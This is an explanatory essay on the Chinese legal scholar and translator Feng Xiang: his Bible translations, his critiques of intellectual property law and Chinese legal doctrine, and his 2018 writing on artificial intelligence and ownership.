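# Feng Xiang (冯象): his career in literature and law, and his writing on artificial intelligence

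## Who is Feng Xiang, and how did he move from literature to law?

Feng Xiang (冯象) is a Chinese legal scholar, translator and essayist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Readers outside China mostly know him for a short English essay, "AI Will Spell the End of Capitalism", which argues for taking artificial intelligence out of private hands. It was published in 2018 by The WorldPost, a partnership of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post. Chinese readers had known him for much longer as the translator of *Beowulf* and large parts of the Bible, and as a writer on intellectual property, the legal rights to exclude others from copying or using something intangible, such as a text, an invention or a brand. His legal writing also draws on the Bible. *The End of Intellectual Property* (Feng, 2012) calls pirated copies "our daily bread" and cites the verse in Matthew.

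### From Yunnan to Tsinghua

Students often ask Feng where his ideas come from. In *中国法治与法学出路答客问* (2014; roughly, "Questions and Answers on China's Rule of Law and the Way Out for Legal Studies"), he put the Cultural Revolution first and books second. He lived through two years of what he calls a revolutionary storm, during which his parents fell from favour and were held in a "cowshed", as improvised places of detention were then called. He then went to the countryside under the state's programme for urban school-leavers and spent nine years farming and teaching among several ethnic minorities in a border area of Yunnan, in the far southwest. He says his outlook and values took shape in that period.

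Feng calls the experience precious but the policy a failure. He estimates that eight or nine in ten of the schoolmates who went with him lost their chance of an education, and some died of illness or in accidents. Although his later writing defended China's revolution and criticized its market reforms, he has never claimed that the revolution went well for his own friends.

These years also suggest Feng's rough age. He counts himself among the youngest of the *lao san jie* (老三届), the secondary-school classes of 1966, 1967 and 1968. The youngest of those pupils had started secondary school in 1965, at twelve or thirteen, so he was probably born in the early 1950s. *I am Alpha*, Mishra's review of Feng's 2018 book on law and artificial intelligence, gives 1957, which can hardly be right. A boy born in 1957 was nine when the Cultural Revolution began, too young for secondary school. Since Feng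 was already a college student in 1980, he would also have had to start his nine years of farm work and teaching at fourteen or younger.

Feng began learning foreign languages in Yunnan without a school to teach him. In a 2010 memoir of his uncle Zhao Wanli, a rare-book librarian, he recalls that another uncle, who had studied in Britain, corrected his exercises by mail. He took a BA in English at Kunming Teachers College, where he was studying in 1980, and within a few years he was working towards an MA in English and American literature at Peking University. His teacher Li Funing had studied under Wu Mi, a leading figure in literary studies at Tsinghua in the 1920s. Feng then earned a PhD in medieval literature at Harvard, followed by a law degree (JD) at Yale. His academic profile lists all four degrees without years.

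In the 2014 dialogue, Feng comes closest to explaining his move to law when he advises students to study another field first, as he did. He prefers the American system, in which law is a graduate subject. He says law requires little prior knowledge, so people who have studied another field will have no trouble with it, and some experience of life helps. In his view, China wastes talent by making law a first degree. He does not explain there what drew him to law in particular.

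The dates of his books suggest that he kept working in literature after turning to law at Yale. His *Beowulf* appeared in 1992, followed in 1997 by *Intellectual Property in China*, which he published in English as Peter Feng. The second edition of *Intellectual Property in China* came out in 2003, the same year as his book on King Arthur.

His profile lists no employer between Yale and Tsinghua. According to his essays, he was abroad for at least part of that time and made trips home to lecture. He published steadily, producing the literary books, the first volumes of the Bible and essays on law. He arrived at Tsinghua in autumn 2009, and in a talk at its law school on 9 November he said he had been in Beijing for only a month. By 2011 he was signing his papers as Mei Ru'ao Chair Professor, a title that honours the Chinese judge at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal. He kept a study in Newburyport,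 Massachusetts, and signed the preface to his New Testament there in March 2010. Mishra, writing after the 2018 book, describes him simply as Professor of Law at Tsinghua.

### The translator

The Beijing publisher Sanlian brought out Feng's Chinese version of *Beowulf*, an Old English alliterative epic about a warrior who fights three monsters. His Arthurian book, *Glass Island* (玻璃岛), subtitled "Arthur and My Three Thousand Years", followed in 2003. In March 2010 he said he had spent almost nine years working on the Bible, so he had begun about two years before *Glass Island* appeared. Genesis came out in 2004, the Five Books of Moses in 2006, the Wisdom Books in 2008 and the New Testament in 2010, the last three from Oxford University Press in Hong Kong. A simplified-character edition of the Five Books for mainland readers came out in 2013, according to ideobook's listing, *冯象译注:《摩西五经》*.

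Feng translates from the standard critical editions of the Hebrew and the Greek. Square brackets in his New Testament mark words he has supplied, and an asterisk marks passages missing from the early manuscripts, such as the long ending of Mark. Short notes inside the text explain a term, give a variant reading or point out where older Chinese versions went wrong. In an essay about footnotes, he says he spends at least half of his time on the Bible on other people's notes and commentaries, and only then translates and writes his own notes.

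The older version he mainly has in mind is the Union Version of 1919, translated by British and American missionaries and long the standard Bible of Chinese Protestants. The first line of the Sermon on the Mount, usually "Blessed are the poor in spirit" in English Bibles, is 虚心的人有福了 in the Union Version. *Xuxin* (虚心) ordinarily means modest or open to advice, so a Chinese reader learns that modest people are blessed. Feng translates the line as 福哉,苦灵的人, roughly "Blessed, the bitter in spirit".

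His argument rests on the Greek word *ptochoi*. Its root sense is someone who cowers or begs, and Homer uses it for beggars. By the time of Jesus it mostly meant the poor as opposed to the rich, as it does in Luke's version of the same saying. "Spirit", in Hebrew usage, can mean the whole living person. So he reads the line as blessing people who are poor and, according to his note, willingly poor. He also thinks the missionaries' wording had a social effect, because it removed the poor from the opening line of what he regards as a gospel for the poor. He is plainly right about *ptochoi*, but "willingly" is an interpretation, and *kuling* (苦灵) is odd enough in Chinese that most readers will need the note to find either meaning.

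The word also had a private meaning for him. In the dedication that ends the preface to the New Testament, he recalls days nearly forty years earlier in the Ailao mountains of Yunnan, when he and others were "bitter in spirit" together, and blessed.

Feng is not a literalist by temperament. Writing about Edward FitzGerald's very free English version of the *Rubaiyat*, he agrees with FitzGerald that a live sparrow is better than a stuffed eagle, and he regrets that FitzGerald later revised the text to bring it closer to the Persian. He is much stricter with scripture, where he wants the reader to notice that the ideas are foreign, even if this makes the Chinese somewhat harder to read.

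Wang Rengfu was an early admirer of Feng's translation of the Five Books of Moses, which he reviewed in *筆力萬鈞* (an idiom for writing of great force), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in 2007. Wang thought the translation brought out the grandeur of the Bible as literature. He joked that it was a marriage between families of equal standing, because these books are also known as the Law and Feng had a Harvard doctorate in medieval literature and a law degree from Yale.

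In 2010, scholars attached to the Hong Kong Bible Society criticized Feng more harshly. He told a Hong Kong weekly that they had accused him of borrowing heavily and without acknowledgement from the New Jerusalem Bible, an English version derived from a French one. His answer is mostly scornful (he invites them to burn his books at the church door), but it contains one good argument. The society had just published a revision of the Union Version with corrections he had already urged in print, such as better words for "persecute" and "be amazed", so he said that by his accusers' own test they had borrowed from him.

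Translators who share a Greek text and scholarship will often agree, so agreement alone proves little. A long run of notes that matched in selection and wording, including mistakes, would be stronger evidence. Feng does not go through the disputed notes in his reply to rule out such a match, so the charge is neither proved nor fully answered.

### What literature gave the lawyer

Feng's work in law and literature shaped each other, and the influence of law is easy to see in his translations. When Pilate asks Jesus whether he is the king of the Jews, the Greek reply is literally "you say". The Union Version has 你说的是, "what you say is so". Feng objects that this turns the answer into a confession, in which Jesus admits the charge and the crucifixion becomes lawful. He reads the phrase as an Aramaic idiom, "that is what *you* say", a polite denial. Other readers hear an evasion more than a denial,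 but either way the Union Version has Jesus plead guilty, and it took someone with legal training to object.

Literature also shaped how Feng argues about law. In his legal essays, he quotes scripture much as other lawyers quote cases, and he tends to build his arguments around a story. *The End of Intellectual Property* closes with Paul on the road to Damascus. Paul dropped circumcision and the food laws so that non-Jews could join the new faith, and Feng offers him as a model for lawyers whose own rules no longer hold. In the November 2009 talk at Tsinghua, he told students that legal education reminded him of a scene from Nietzsche in which an old hermit sits in the forest singing praises to God and has not heard that God is dead.

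Feng sometimes relies mostly on a story to make his point. In the 2014 dialogue he retells a reply that the economist Joseph Stiglitz gave at Tsinghua when someone asked him why economists predict so badly. In Feng's telling, Stiglitz said that economics was never meant to predict anything, and that it comforts rich people who have heard what Jesus said about the camel and the eye of the needle. Feng then says that talk of sacred property and fair procedure comforts the urban middle class in the same way. The joke is good and Feng's claim may even be true, but his only support for it is the comparison.

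Mishra has a related complaint about the 2018 book *Ego Alpha*, whose title comes from the Book of Revelation. He admires its poetic and allegorical style but finds the narrative fragmented and without "a cohesive central argument".

The Bible work also made Feng suspicious of doctrine. He calls the Bible a graveyard of theological doctrines, and says that nobody can annotate it properly without examining them critically. One of his regular examples is the opening of John's Gospel, where the Union Version translates *logos*, "word", as *dao* (道), the "way" of Chinese philosophy. The same version uses *dao* in places for "truth" and "faith". Feng argues that merging these terms changed what the text teaches. He doubts the translators were careless, and suspects that the missionaries chose the word because it was effective with Chinese listeners. He considers the result a bad translation, but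 also an achievement of Chinese Christianity.

So Feng habitually asks what a doctrine was for and who found it useful. By 2014 he was asking this about the doctrines taught in Chinese law schools, which he thought even flimsier than theology. His answers are harder to check there, because there is no original text to compare them with. Anyone with some Greek can open the Gospel of John to check his claim that the missionaries changed a text, but his claim that a legal doctrine exists to soothe one class or to keep law teachers employed needs evidence about what those people do and believe.

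## What did he argue about intellectual property and Chinese law?

Feng distrusted the rule of law before he studied law. In an essay posted on the website Ideobook, he recalls a friend who took up law and spent a summer in the late 1980s in the office of Michael Dukakis, then governor of Massachusetts. Her stories of how the lawyers there manoeuvred made him wonder whether this "dirty rule of law" was China's future, and he asked a lawyer he knew about applying to law school himself. The lawyer encouraged him and lent him a book by Duncan Kennedy, an old classmate of the lawyer's. Kennedy led the critical legal studies movement at Harvard, whose scholars treated legal reasoning as a form of politics.

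His first book on law, *Intellectual Property in China*, was a specialist work of 329 pages, and the second edition is more than eighty pages longer. He also wrote short essays for Chinese readers and collected them in *Wooden-Leg Justice* (木腿正义, 1999) and *Notes on Politics and Law* (政法笔记, 2004). The second title plays on *zhengfa* (政法), "politics-and-law", the Communist Party's term for courts, prosecutors and police working together under its leadership. The essays discuss questions such as who may profit from the likeness of the writer Lu Xun.

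### The Qiu Ju debate

Feng's best-known early essay is about Zhang Yimou's film *The Story of Qiu Ju* (1992). In the film, a peasant taunts his village head for having four daughters and no son to carry on his line, and the village head kicks him in the groin. The peasant's pregnant wife, Qiu Ju, wants a *shuofa* (说法), roughly an explanation with an apology in it, and takes her complaint from office to office until it reaches a court. The village head then helps her through a dangerous labour, she has a son, and the families make peace. But the police take the village head away after an X-ray shows that her husband's rib was broken. Qiu Ju never asked for that and cannot understand it.

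The legal scholar Su Li made the film a standard text for Chinese jurists in 1996. Jiang Shigong (2019) traces the later argument in *批判法律理论的谱系* ("A Genealogy of Critical Legal Theory"). Su Li held that state law, largely borrowed from the West, had a category for the rib injury but none for what Qiu Ju wanted. He thought China should build a legal order drawing on "native resources", including the customs of villages like hers.

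Feng answered in the magazine *Dushu* in 1997. He argued that Qiu Ju went to the state because the village had failed her. If custom could have settled the quarrel, she would have stayed at home, so custom was a poor foundation for the better law Su Li wanted. Su Li also treated her confusion as a fault that a more Chinese rule of law could repair, whereas Feng thought a modern legal system depended on it. In his view, officials and lawyers have authority because most people do not know the rules, and campaigns to educate the "legally illiterate" (法盲) keep defining a class of people who need educating. He ended with a science-fiction parable about a civilization near the star Vega, whose members watch human beings who live inside a game without knowing its rules.

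Feng was therefore attacking the rule of law itself, whereas Su Li had attacked one theory of it. Jiang considers Feng's critique one of two high points of Chinese critical legal theory. The other is a 2005 essay by Zhao Xiaoli, who argued that the court saw only damaged labour power in the husband's injury, while Qiu Ju saw a threat to the family line. In the preface to *Notes on Politics and Law*, Feng predicted that China's rule of law, once complete, would be one more province of the empire of capital.

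Judging by the plot alone, Feng's first point against Su Li seems right. The second is harder to assess. Every specialised body of rules, including tax codes and Party discipline, confuses outsiders, but this does not mean that anyone needs the confusion or would lose if it were reduced. A film cannot settle the matter either. Jiang writes openly that a fictional story is sometimes "truer" than historical material, in the sense that it better supplies what a legal theory needs to prove itself, which is a good reason to use films only for illustration.

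Feng widened the claim in about 2016, at a conference for the twentieth anniversary of Su Li's book on native resources. He said that people in China had largely become new Qiu Jus, and that this was why her story still appealed to them.

### "The End of Intellectual Property"

Feng argued that intellectual property, as law schools teach it and states enforce it, "has come to its end". He made this claim in his main English article on the subject, which he wrote in September 2011 and gave as a keynote that November at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. The article starts with examples from daily life. Officials in Kunming had just shut 22 fake Apple stores after a foreign tourist noticed that details of the shops were wrong, and Feng expected others to open nearby because customers wanted them. At Xiushui Street in Beijing, Western tourists and Chinese office workers were happily buying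 counterfeit watches and shoes side by side.

Feng then turns to a US International Trade Commission estimate, reported by a Chinese news site, that the American copyright and software industry lost $48 billion in revenue and 2.1 million jobs to infringement in China in 2009. He calls such claims unverifiable and says they rest on the "absurd assumption" that Chinese users could and would pay American prices for the software and films they copy. But if the estimate is true, he argues, the United States has put up with enormous damage since the 1990s without finding a way to stop it, so the international regime must be unenforceable.

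This is a clever use of a figure he doubts, but the conclusion does not follow, because a government may tolerate widespread lawbreaking that would cost too much to stop and still benefit from the law. Feng also thought that an all-out trade war over intellectual property was "not an option". In 2018 the United States put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, citing China's treatment of American technology and intellectual property as a main reason.

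#### Two explanations he rejects

Feng disputes the theory, held by many commentators, that piracy would fade as China grew richer because Chinese companies with their own technology would want it protected. He argues that China had already become much more of a market economy, with the private sector producing 70% of GDP, and that piracy was flourishing as never before. He also calls the theory circular because its supporters assume that strong protection and advanced development go together, then explain weak protection by a lack of development.

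Feng also rejects the cultural explanation. He accepts that some old customs, such as businessmen and officials keeping concubines, had returned since the 1980s. But he argues that public ownership of inventions and brand names was a socialist practice, not a traditional one, so resistance to private ownership should have weakened when China turned to the market. He says no one had shown that Chinese tradition was especially hostile to intellectual property, which developed in the capitalist West and was foreign to traditional societies everywhere. He also warns Western critics that if culture is the cause, any country can claim exemption on the ground that nobody may order it to change its culture.

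His criticism of the legal scholar Randall Peerenboom, who had listed the institutional obstacles to a law-based system in China, is less convincing. Feng finds it contradictory to blame both deference to authority and the fragmentation of authority, but the two can coexist, as when villagers defer to a county official who ignores Beijing.

#### What the statutes were for

Feng's own explanation begins with why China adopted these laws at all. In his account, each of the three main systems helped to take apart a piece of the socialist economy:

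- **Trademarks (1983).** A central register replaced brands that regions and government departments had assigned to goods, so that enterprises could compete in a market.
- **Patents (1985).** The new rules helped turn the socialist work unit, which had organised people's whole working lives, into an ordinary employer. An invention made there could now count as work for hire.
- **Copyright (1990).** Protection reached back to works made before the law existed, including works made in the service of the revolution. Anyone in a dispute over such a work had to argue in terms of private authors and owners.

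The copyright example is the best part of the article. Courts did have to assign owners to works from a time when nobody had thought of them as property, and Jiang credits Feng with prompting later research on the problem, including Su Li's work on the dispute over rights to the revolutionary ballet *The Red Detachment of Women*. Feng also notes that China had intellectual property statutes long before it had a civil code. His argument is weaker when he moves from the statutes' effect to their purpose, since he says himself that trade talks with the United States and the effort to join the World Trade Organization were the main influences on how China drafted them.

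#### Why enforcement fails, and who gains

Just as China was building this system, two worldwide changes undermined it. The first was the internet. Feng argues that a legal monopoly over something copyable can survive only while copying is slow and expensive. He remembers duplicating books by mimeograph, which took skill and patience. Once anyone could copy a film by touching a phone, infringement spread from a few businesses to nearly everybody.

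The second was outsourcing. When a Western company moves production to China to save money, engineers, managers and know-how move too. Local suppliers learn to make the same goods, and some then make them without a licence. Foreign companies moved there anyway because it was profitable. Feng points out that many counterfeiters were contractors of the foreign companies that complained about them, or suppliers to those contractors.

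This leads him to what he calls the "lower form of the rule of law" (*di fazhi*, 低法治), in which rules exist but are loosely enforced. Chinese companies could imitate, adapt and improve products with little legal risk, and so took markets from competitors in stricter countries. Feng concludes that those countries would have to loosen their own enforcement to keep up. He considers weak protection a sign of a mature legal system, well suited to global capitalism. He argues that lawyers would need a new jurisprudence to describe it, but does not say what rules that jurisprudence would contain.

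China grew fast while enforcing these laws loosely, but many poor countries enforced them just as loosely and did not grow. Feng makes no comparison that would separate the effect of lax enforcement from that of cheap labour, public investment or schooling.

Jiang presents the lower form of the rule of law as Feng's name for the socialist tradition, which protected public over private ownership. But in the 2012 article the term describes how a capitalist economy competes, and in the 2014 Wuhan dialogue Feng mentions the Party's political-legal tradition separately from the "low rule of law" of the new century.

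### Enforcement since 2012

Feng told authors and business owners to expect "even fewer IPR barriers and monopolies", but China has since moved in the opposite direction. It had no specialised intellectual property court when he wrote, and now has four, with 33 tribunals in local courts, according to *2025년 중국 법원의 지식재산권 사법 보호 현황 보고서 발표* (2026), the law firm Kangxin's Korean summary of the Supreme People's Court's annual report. Another court inside the Supreme People's Court handles technical cases.

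Chinese courts concluded about 2.5 million first-instance intellectual property cases from 2021 to 2025, 64% more than in the previous five years, according to official figures in *China's courts conclude 2.5m IP cases in five years* (Cao, 2026). But the annual caseload has stopped growing. A chart in the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026 shows about 541,000 cases in 2021 and between 480,000 and 496,000 in every year since.

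Criminal enforcement is still rising. Courts sentenced 19,000 people for intellectual property crimes in 2025, 6.2% more than the year before. Prosecutors charged 19,102 people and decided not to prosecute another 5,105, according to their white paper, as reported in China Daily's *SPP to step up IPR crime enforcement, strengthen specialized teams* (2026).

Chinese courts can now also award punitive damages, a multiple of the loss or the infringer's profit, for deliberate and serious infringement. They did so in 505 cases in 2025, for a total of 1.8 billion yuan, according to Cao. In one case over stolen machine-tool secrets, the Supreme People's Court tripled the damages and ordered the infringers to pay 380 million yuan. Such awards are still rare, made in about one in a thousand of the cases that courts concluded that year. China IP Law Update's *Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme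 People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also describes large verdicts as relatively rare.

Some of this even supports the theory that Feng called circular, because Chinese companies with technology to protect do seem to want protection, much as the commentators had expected. Foreign, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan parties appeared in only 16.9% of new cases at the top court's Intellectual Property Court in 2025, according to Asia IP's *Foreign-related IP cases grow in China, 2025 report shows* (2026). The rest were disputes among mainland parties. If foreign pressure alone drove enforcement, most cases should involve foreign companies.

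None of these figures measures piracy. A lawsuit may show that an owner can now get a remedy, or that someone is still copying, and usually it shows both. Some plaintiffs sue as a business. In 2025 courts threw out 2,331 cases and imposed 694 penalties in a campaign against abusive mass litigation over intellectual property. China IPR's *Reading the SPC IP Court's 2025 Annual Report* (2026) advises readers to look at both the headline numbers in the official reports and what the reports leave out. The government publishes a satisfaction score for intellectual property protection, which was 82.81 out of 100 for 2025 according to National Law Review's *Punitive Damages, Plant Varieties, and FRAND* (2026), but people who are satisfied with the system may still buy counterfeits.

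Feng may have been right that ordinary people would go on copying, but he was wrong that the state would give up on intellectual property. His older prediction, in *Notes on Politics and Law*, that Chinese law would soon become a working instrument of capital has held up better. Courts that triple the damages for stolen trade secrets look more like that than like the end of intellectual property.

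### The old jurisprudence

Two years after the article appeared, Feng criticized law teachers in the 2014 dialogue. It came out of a meeting in Wuhan between scholars who study law with the methods of social science and scholars who work on legal doctrine, the ordering and interpretation of rules and concepts. Feng's published text gives the date only as "this May", but it cites an article of 29 May 2014, and Jiang dates what is evidently the same meeting to 31 May and 1 June 2014.

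Feng calls the prevailing teaching the "old jurisprudence" (旧法学), because he thinks it continues China's pre-1949 legal thought under new foreign labels. He objects mainly to its circular method. Teachers use a principle, often from a foreign textbook about foreign statutes, to explain a rule's wording and pick out typical cases. They then "discover" the same principle in that rule and those cases, so that, he objects, nothing that happens outside the classroom can disprove their conclusion.

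Feng traces this to the years after the Cultural Revolution, when law schools had to start almost from nothing. They copied from the Republican era, Taiwan, Japan and the West because it was quick and cheap, and soon thousands of people made their living from the borrowed material. Feng compares their doctrines to the martial arts in novels, splendid on the page but useless in a fight. Above all, he says, the textbooks never mention the Communist Party, although it founded and leads the system they describe. People with a serious grievance know that a court may be unable to help, or to enforce its judgment, until the Party steps in.

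Feng meant his own teaching as a remedy. Because he supervised doctoral students in intellectual property, he opened an elective called "Intellectual Property and the Chinese Revolution", which any student could take. When some asked what the revolution had to do with it, Feng answered that it had produced both the property system that China never finishes "perfecting" and the public's mixture of love and hatred for property. A course that treated intellectual property as outside Party control, he argued, would miss how it worked. His advice to undergraduates was milder than his rhetoric. He suggested they spend two years learning the doctrines, which are useful for drafting reports and legal opinions, and the next two criticising them with problems from fieldwork.

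The dialogue is one-sided by Feng's own account. He told his audience that the social scientists were the weaker party and that he always spoke for the weaker party, so he could not say anything good about doctrine that day.

### What defenders of doctrine can answer

Few of them responded to the challenge. Jiang mentions that Ji Weidong criticised Su Li's postmodern method in the 1990s and that Su Li replied, but he cites nobody who answered Feng directly. He thinks supporters of the rule of law were busy reforming institutions and had neither the drive nor the ability to argue about theory. Jiang sides with the critics, so his judgement of the supporters' drive and ability needs some discounting. They also had little reason to debate a programme that was becoming law.

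Feng clashed directly with other scholars once, over mediation. Around 2011 he visited a court in Beijing's Fangshan district, where judges tried to settle disputes before trial. He quotes the legal scholar Guo Xiaodong's objection that mediation, unlike an open trial, cannot teach the public the law. Other scholars feared that courts would neglect their proper work. Feng replied that these critics had American or German courts in mind, and that Chinese judges faced far more cases and angrier disputes. He argued that people will respect procedure only after courts have given them substantive justice.

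The courts have moved closer to his view on this question. They now send suitable disputes to mediation first, and in 2025 the top court issued guidance on mediating technical intellectual property cases. But Guo's objection still applies, because a private settlement gives no public reasons that others with the same problem could learn from, and a weak party may settle for less than the law allows.

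Predictability is also the best argument for legal doctrine in general. If judges share settled definitions, people can know roughly where they stand before they sue, and it is harder for a judge to favour a friend. *Intellectual Property Law in China* (2021), a handbook by Peter Ganea, Danny Friedmann and two co-authors, takes this doctrinal approach, explaining the law through many court and administrative decisions. The publisher's description credits the Chinese system with a "sophisticated level of legal certainty", which does not fit Feng's lower form of the rule of law.

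Feng's claim that doctrine has no place in Chinese judicial practice is too strong today. In April 2026 China's top court issued a new interpretation on punitive damages, in force since 1 May. It sets out when an infringement counts as deliberate, for example when a defendant settles, promises to stop and then does the same thing again. It also defines what it means to infringe "as a business" and specifies which measure of profit a judge should multiply. These are doctrinal questions, and the amount a defendant owes may depend on them.

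## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018?

Feng took up artificial intelligence late in his career, and little in his earlier work pointed to it. Feng's academic profile lists his research fields as law and religion, law and ethics, law and literature, and intellectual property together with competitive intelligence. His posts on Ideobook from about 2015 to early 2017 include a retelling of how Jacob got his brother's blessing, a preface to the revised Wisdom Books, a Chinese version of "The End of Intellectual Property" and an interview about the oath that officials swear to the constitution. None of them is about AI. (In the interview he recalls visiting Tsinghua from the University of Hong Kong about twenty years earlier, soon after Tsinghua refounded its law department, which partly fills the gap in his profile between Yale and Tsinghua.)

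The closest piece on the site was by another writer, Li Qiutong, who asked where Chinese health reform was going in an age of big data and intelligent machines. Li argued that markets are governed only by profit, whereas medicine must meet a minimum ethical standard, and that the reforms were leaving the state no role except legal supervision. Feng made much the same argument about AI in 2018. Li's essay may not have influenced him, but readers of the site had already seen the argument.

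By March 2018 Feng was speaking about AI at a workshop in Beijing. He therefore seems to have turned to the subject within about a year, just as it became the most fashionable topic in Chinese law schools.

### A crowded field

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which made AI a national priority. The theme of Chinese legal theorists' annual meeting that year was law in the information age. More than two hundred scholars discussed law and technology, and several universities opened research centres, according to Mao Gaojie (2018) in *人工智能法律问题探析* ("An Analysis of Legal Problems of Artificial Intelligence"). Mao found that companies selling legal services expected AI to replace part of lawyers' work, while officials and court staff hoped it would help them handle too many cases with too few people. Academic lawyers wrote mainly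 about human values, and Mao thought their limited knowledge of the technology held them back.

Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University, was much harsher about the boom. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Studies") she wrote that AI research in her own field, criminal law, had surged from 2017, perhaps because of the signal from the national plan. She thought much of it just attached the words "artificial intelligence" to old subjects. Some scholars had classed thefts from cash machines as AI crime, although China had had cash machines since 1987. Others started from a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, but the machine involved was an ordinary automatic one, and she said that by that standard scholars could have started on AI law with tractor accidents.

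She also complained of false problems. After Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia in October 2017, Chinese jurists began to ask whether taking it apart would be murder. Liu considered Sophia a publicity stunt. She saw no sense in punishing robots, which feel no pain, and said the proposed punishments, such as deleting data or changing a program, were things a repair shop did every day. She also doubted that machines would accept laws drafted by today's professors if they one day surpassed human beings. In his published answers to questions after a lecture in Shanghai in April 2019, Feng raised the same doubt about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

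Her criticism of the scholarship has held up better than her view of the technology. She was sure, for example, that machine-written poems were only word-matching and would never last. As a remedy, she wanted scholars to return to legal doctrine and ask how its existing concepts, such as a person's duty of care, apply when a machine is involved. This put her on the opposite side from Feng in his quarrel with the law schools.

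#### Yu Chengfeng on the "death" of law

Yu Chengfeng (2018), a lecturer at Beihang University, thought the danger to law was real. His article *法律的"死亡"* ("The 'Death' of Law") starts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that law exists to keep people's expectations stable. If a debtor doesn't pay, a court insists that he should have, rather than revising its idea of what debtors do. Yu calls this "deep non-learning", a play on the "deep learning" of AI research. It saves an enormous amount of effort because a landowner, for instance, need not persuade everyone else one by one that the land is his.

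A machine learning system, by contrast, adjusts to whatever it observes. Yu argues that people put up with law that does not learn because learning was slow and expensive, and that cheap computing removes that reason. He describes three stages. Software first helps lawyers do their existing work faster. Then it makes some offences impossible, as when a self-driving car cannot exceed the speed limit. Finally, contracts execute automatically, and nobody needs a court to enforce them. In Yu's account, law as we know it dies when rules change as soon as a problem arises.

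Yu expected a great deal from blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can run such contracts. A program can release a payment automatically, but it can't determine whether the roof was properly mended. His second stage has held up better and is close to what Feng later called hard rules. Yu starts by asking what law does for a society and whether machines could do it instead, whereas Feng starts by asking who owns the machines. Yu touches on that question only briefly, when he warns that business or technical interests may come to control code without any democratic check.

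#### Planning and communism return

Others also connected AI with socialism. People in China were already debating whether big data could revive the planned economy when the economist Xu Chenggang (2018) argued in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial Intelligence, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions") that it could not, partly because the data come from markets.

That October Kou Zonglai (2018), in *AI已经到来,共产主义还会远吗*, adapted Shelley's line about winter and spring to ask whether communism could be far off now that AI had come. Kou, an economist at Fudan University, saw three options for workers replaced by machines in mass production. They could do what AI cannot do, move into markets too small to be worth automating, or work because they want to, as Marx imagined people doing under communism. The third option required society first to resolve the conflict between social production and private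 ownership. Kou told readers they could take the article as science fiction. Like Feng, he drew on the Bible, opening with Adam and Eve, so Feng's mixture of Marx, scripture and robots was less unusual in China in 2018 than it must have looked in Washington.

### The Beijing workshop and the essay

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, had recently opened a China Center in Beijing. In December 2017 the center and Peking University held a conference on humanistic machines and "silicon-based humans". Chen Xiaoping, whose team built the humanoid robot Jia Jia, spoke at it, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*. On 17 and 18 March 2018 the center held the first of a series of workshops on AI, robotics and society.

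More than forty people came from Tsinghua and other universities, research institutes and finance. The Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics* summarises several of the talks. Chen spoke again. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described his attempt to build machines modelled on the brain, including a test of whether a robot could recognise itself in a mirror. Luo Dingsheng of Peking University talked about nursing robots, and worried about old people's privacy and about children leaving their parents' care to a machine. Ownership hardly comes up in these summaries, except perhaps in Luo's hope that state and private developers would work together on care for the old.

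According to the publisher's note to *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, Feng was at the center's AI workshop in Beijing that March. The institute's account does not name him, but it lists session speakers only for the first day, so he may well have spoken on the second.

*'Big data' makes enough-for-all economy possible*, in the American newspaper Tribuno del Pueblo, describes Feng as "speaking to a Los Angeles policy institute". The phrase correctly describes his hosts, but it has caused some confusion because a reader would naturally assume he was in California. The publisher's note is the better source for where he spoke.

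The workshop also helps to explain how a Chinese law professor who wrote mostly in Chinese came to write for American newspaper readers. Roger Ames, the China Center's academic director, opened the meeting by describing the institute's work to bring Chinese voices to Western thinkers and policymakers. The institute already had an outlet for this work in The WorldPost, which published the essay around the start of May. Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018), a blog post of 10 May, described the essay as new and said Feng had adapted it from his speech.

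*New Perspectives Quarterly* reprinted the essay later in 2018, in volume 35, number 3, pages 9 to 11. His family name is Feng, but Mishra cites the reprint under "Xiang, F.", and Boing Boing also calls him Xiang, so searching under both names may help in finding it.

### *Ego Alpha*

Feng's book on the subject came out the same year from the China University of Political Science and Law Press in Beijing. Its Chinese title, 我是阿尔法, means "I am Alpha", and the subtitle is "On Law and Artificial Intelligence". The title comes from the Book of Revelation, where the divine speaker says "I am the Alpha and the Omega", the first and last letters of the Greek alphabet. Feng prints the verse at the front in Latin and Chinese. Mishra takes the allusion to mean that AI begins a new age and may end the old legal order. That is a natural reading of the full verse, though the title includes only "Alpha",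 the beginning.

The preface contrasts revolutionary ideals of collective ownership with Western-style intellectual property, and presents AI and digital technology as a new challenge to the latter. Judging by Mishra's summary, six chapters follow, and only the last is mainly about AI.

The first is a partly autobiographical story of coming through hardship, which Feng uses to introduce his ideas about justice and social change. The second, which Mishra considers the key to the whole book, describes how globalization and the internet have changed what intellectual property law is for and how far anyone can enforce it. Its examples are music sharing, piracy and open-source software. "The End of Intellectual Property", which Feng had online by March 2012, covers the same subject. The chapter seems to go further than the article, because in it Feng wants the law to support open collaboration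 in place of strict ownership. This gives the new jurisprudence he had called for a direction, but not yet a set of rules.

In the next chapter, Feng treats the rise of AI and the decline of intellectual property as China's chance to build a legal system from its own history. He criticizes the "constitutional voids" left by incomplete reform and tells legal scholars to give up a "colonial" habit of copying Western models. Here too, he had been saying much of this for years. In an interview on legal education that Tsinghua posted in November 2015, he repeated his attack on the old jurisprudence, called legal education as a whole a failure and wanted to rebuild its ethics. In the book, he adds that AI makes this a good moment to start.

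The next chapter compares intellectual property to a peacock's tail. The tail doesn't help the bird fly or find food, but it impresses other peacocks, and Feng thinks intellectual property likewise brings more prestige than practical use. He also says that it stifles innovation and encourages monopoly. The two complaints are in tension, because an ornament that does nothing can't shut a competitor out of a market. They are consistent only if he means that the rights are useless to society but useful to their owners, as the tail is to the peacock.

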